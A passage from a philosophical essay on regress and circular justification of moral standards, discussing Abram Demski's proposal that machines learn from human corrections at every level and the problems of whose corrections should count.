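An endless regress is a problem only if we have to reach the end before we can do something. If the chooser ought to take B, then it is true that the chooser ought to take B, and it is true that this is true, and so on. Nobody has to work through that series to know that the chooser ought to take B. By contrast, a person who insists on justifying every standard by a further standard before using it will never use any. Likewise, a person who accepts the tortoise's demand for a new premise before each step will never reach a conclusion.

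Circular support can be harmless too. We might use Isabelle to verify a proof that Isabelle's own method of checking is reliable. This would be worth doing because failure could reveal a mistake. Success would be weaker evidence, since a faulty checker may wrongly accept the proof. Similarly, if a moral standard fails its own test, we have a reason to look more closely at it. But if it passes in the way the adding program does, that should carry no weight with someone who favours Ben.

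If Dworkin was right that only moral claims can support moral claims, any defence of a moral standard must eventually stop, go round in a circle, or continue forever. A wide circle seems the most promising of these. For example, a standard might fit a large number of judgements about particular cases, many of which we would have made without it. This is still circular in the sense that no premise comes from outside ethics. But the judgements could have conflicted with the standard, so the comparison is a real test, unlike the adding program's endorsement of itself, which could not have failed.

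### Demski's proposal to accept correction at every level

The AI researcher Abram Demski has proposed a way to live with the regress. He thinks people are uncertain about what is right, how to learn what is right, how to judge ways of learning, and so on. He therefore wants machines to learn from people's corrections at each of these levels without treating any as final. People can give only a limited number of corrections, so the machine would have to apply what it learns at one level to others.

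Suppose a user tells the compromise program that choosing A was wrong, and the program responds by raising *k*. The user later explains that they objected because Ben is a child, not because they generally favour whoever gets less. An ordinary learning program would treat this explanation as one more example, but Demski's would also reconsider what the first correction meant, lower *k* again, and perhaps become slower to generalize from a single complaint. This is a clear improvement on Delphi's kind of training, which rewards a program for reproducing people's answers, even ones they would later take back.

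In an online discussion of the proposal, one critic objected that such a system still needs a formal framework, with assumptions that the system couldn't revise. Carroll's dialogue suggests that the critic is partly right. When a correction arrives, the program already running has to determine what the correction changes. The correction could change that program too, so every part of the system may be open to revision at some time. But the running version always determines how the next revision goes, and if it misinterprets corrections badly enough, it will also misinterpret the ones meant to fix this.

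It is also unclear whose corrections should count. Ben's supporters will tell the program to raise *k*, and Ann's will tell it to lower *k*. If the program obeys whoever spoke last, it will behave like the deliberator whose verdict depended on the order of the arguments. If it gives some people's corrections more weight, someone has to choose the weights. The program also needs a way to respond to a user who says Ben's interests don't matter at all. Higher-level corrections could address each of these problems, but people may disagree about those corrections for the same reasons they disagree about Ann and Ben.

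Demski doesn't expect anyone to specify human values completely. He hopes the machine will eventually reason closely enough to how people do, or would want to, that the remaining uncertainty won't be a concern. Another reader found this hard to reconcile with keeping every level open, since it implies that at some point we can stop. Stopping there may be sensible, but Ann's and Ben's supporters could again disagree about whether the machine reasons as people would want to.

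"Machines should accept correction at every level" is a claim about procedure, but it isn't morally neutral, because it gives the people who make the corrections power over what the machine does. Its main advantage is practical. If adding up benefits is a mistake, the machine can stop doing it, provided that somebody notices the mistake and the machine accepts the correction.
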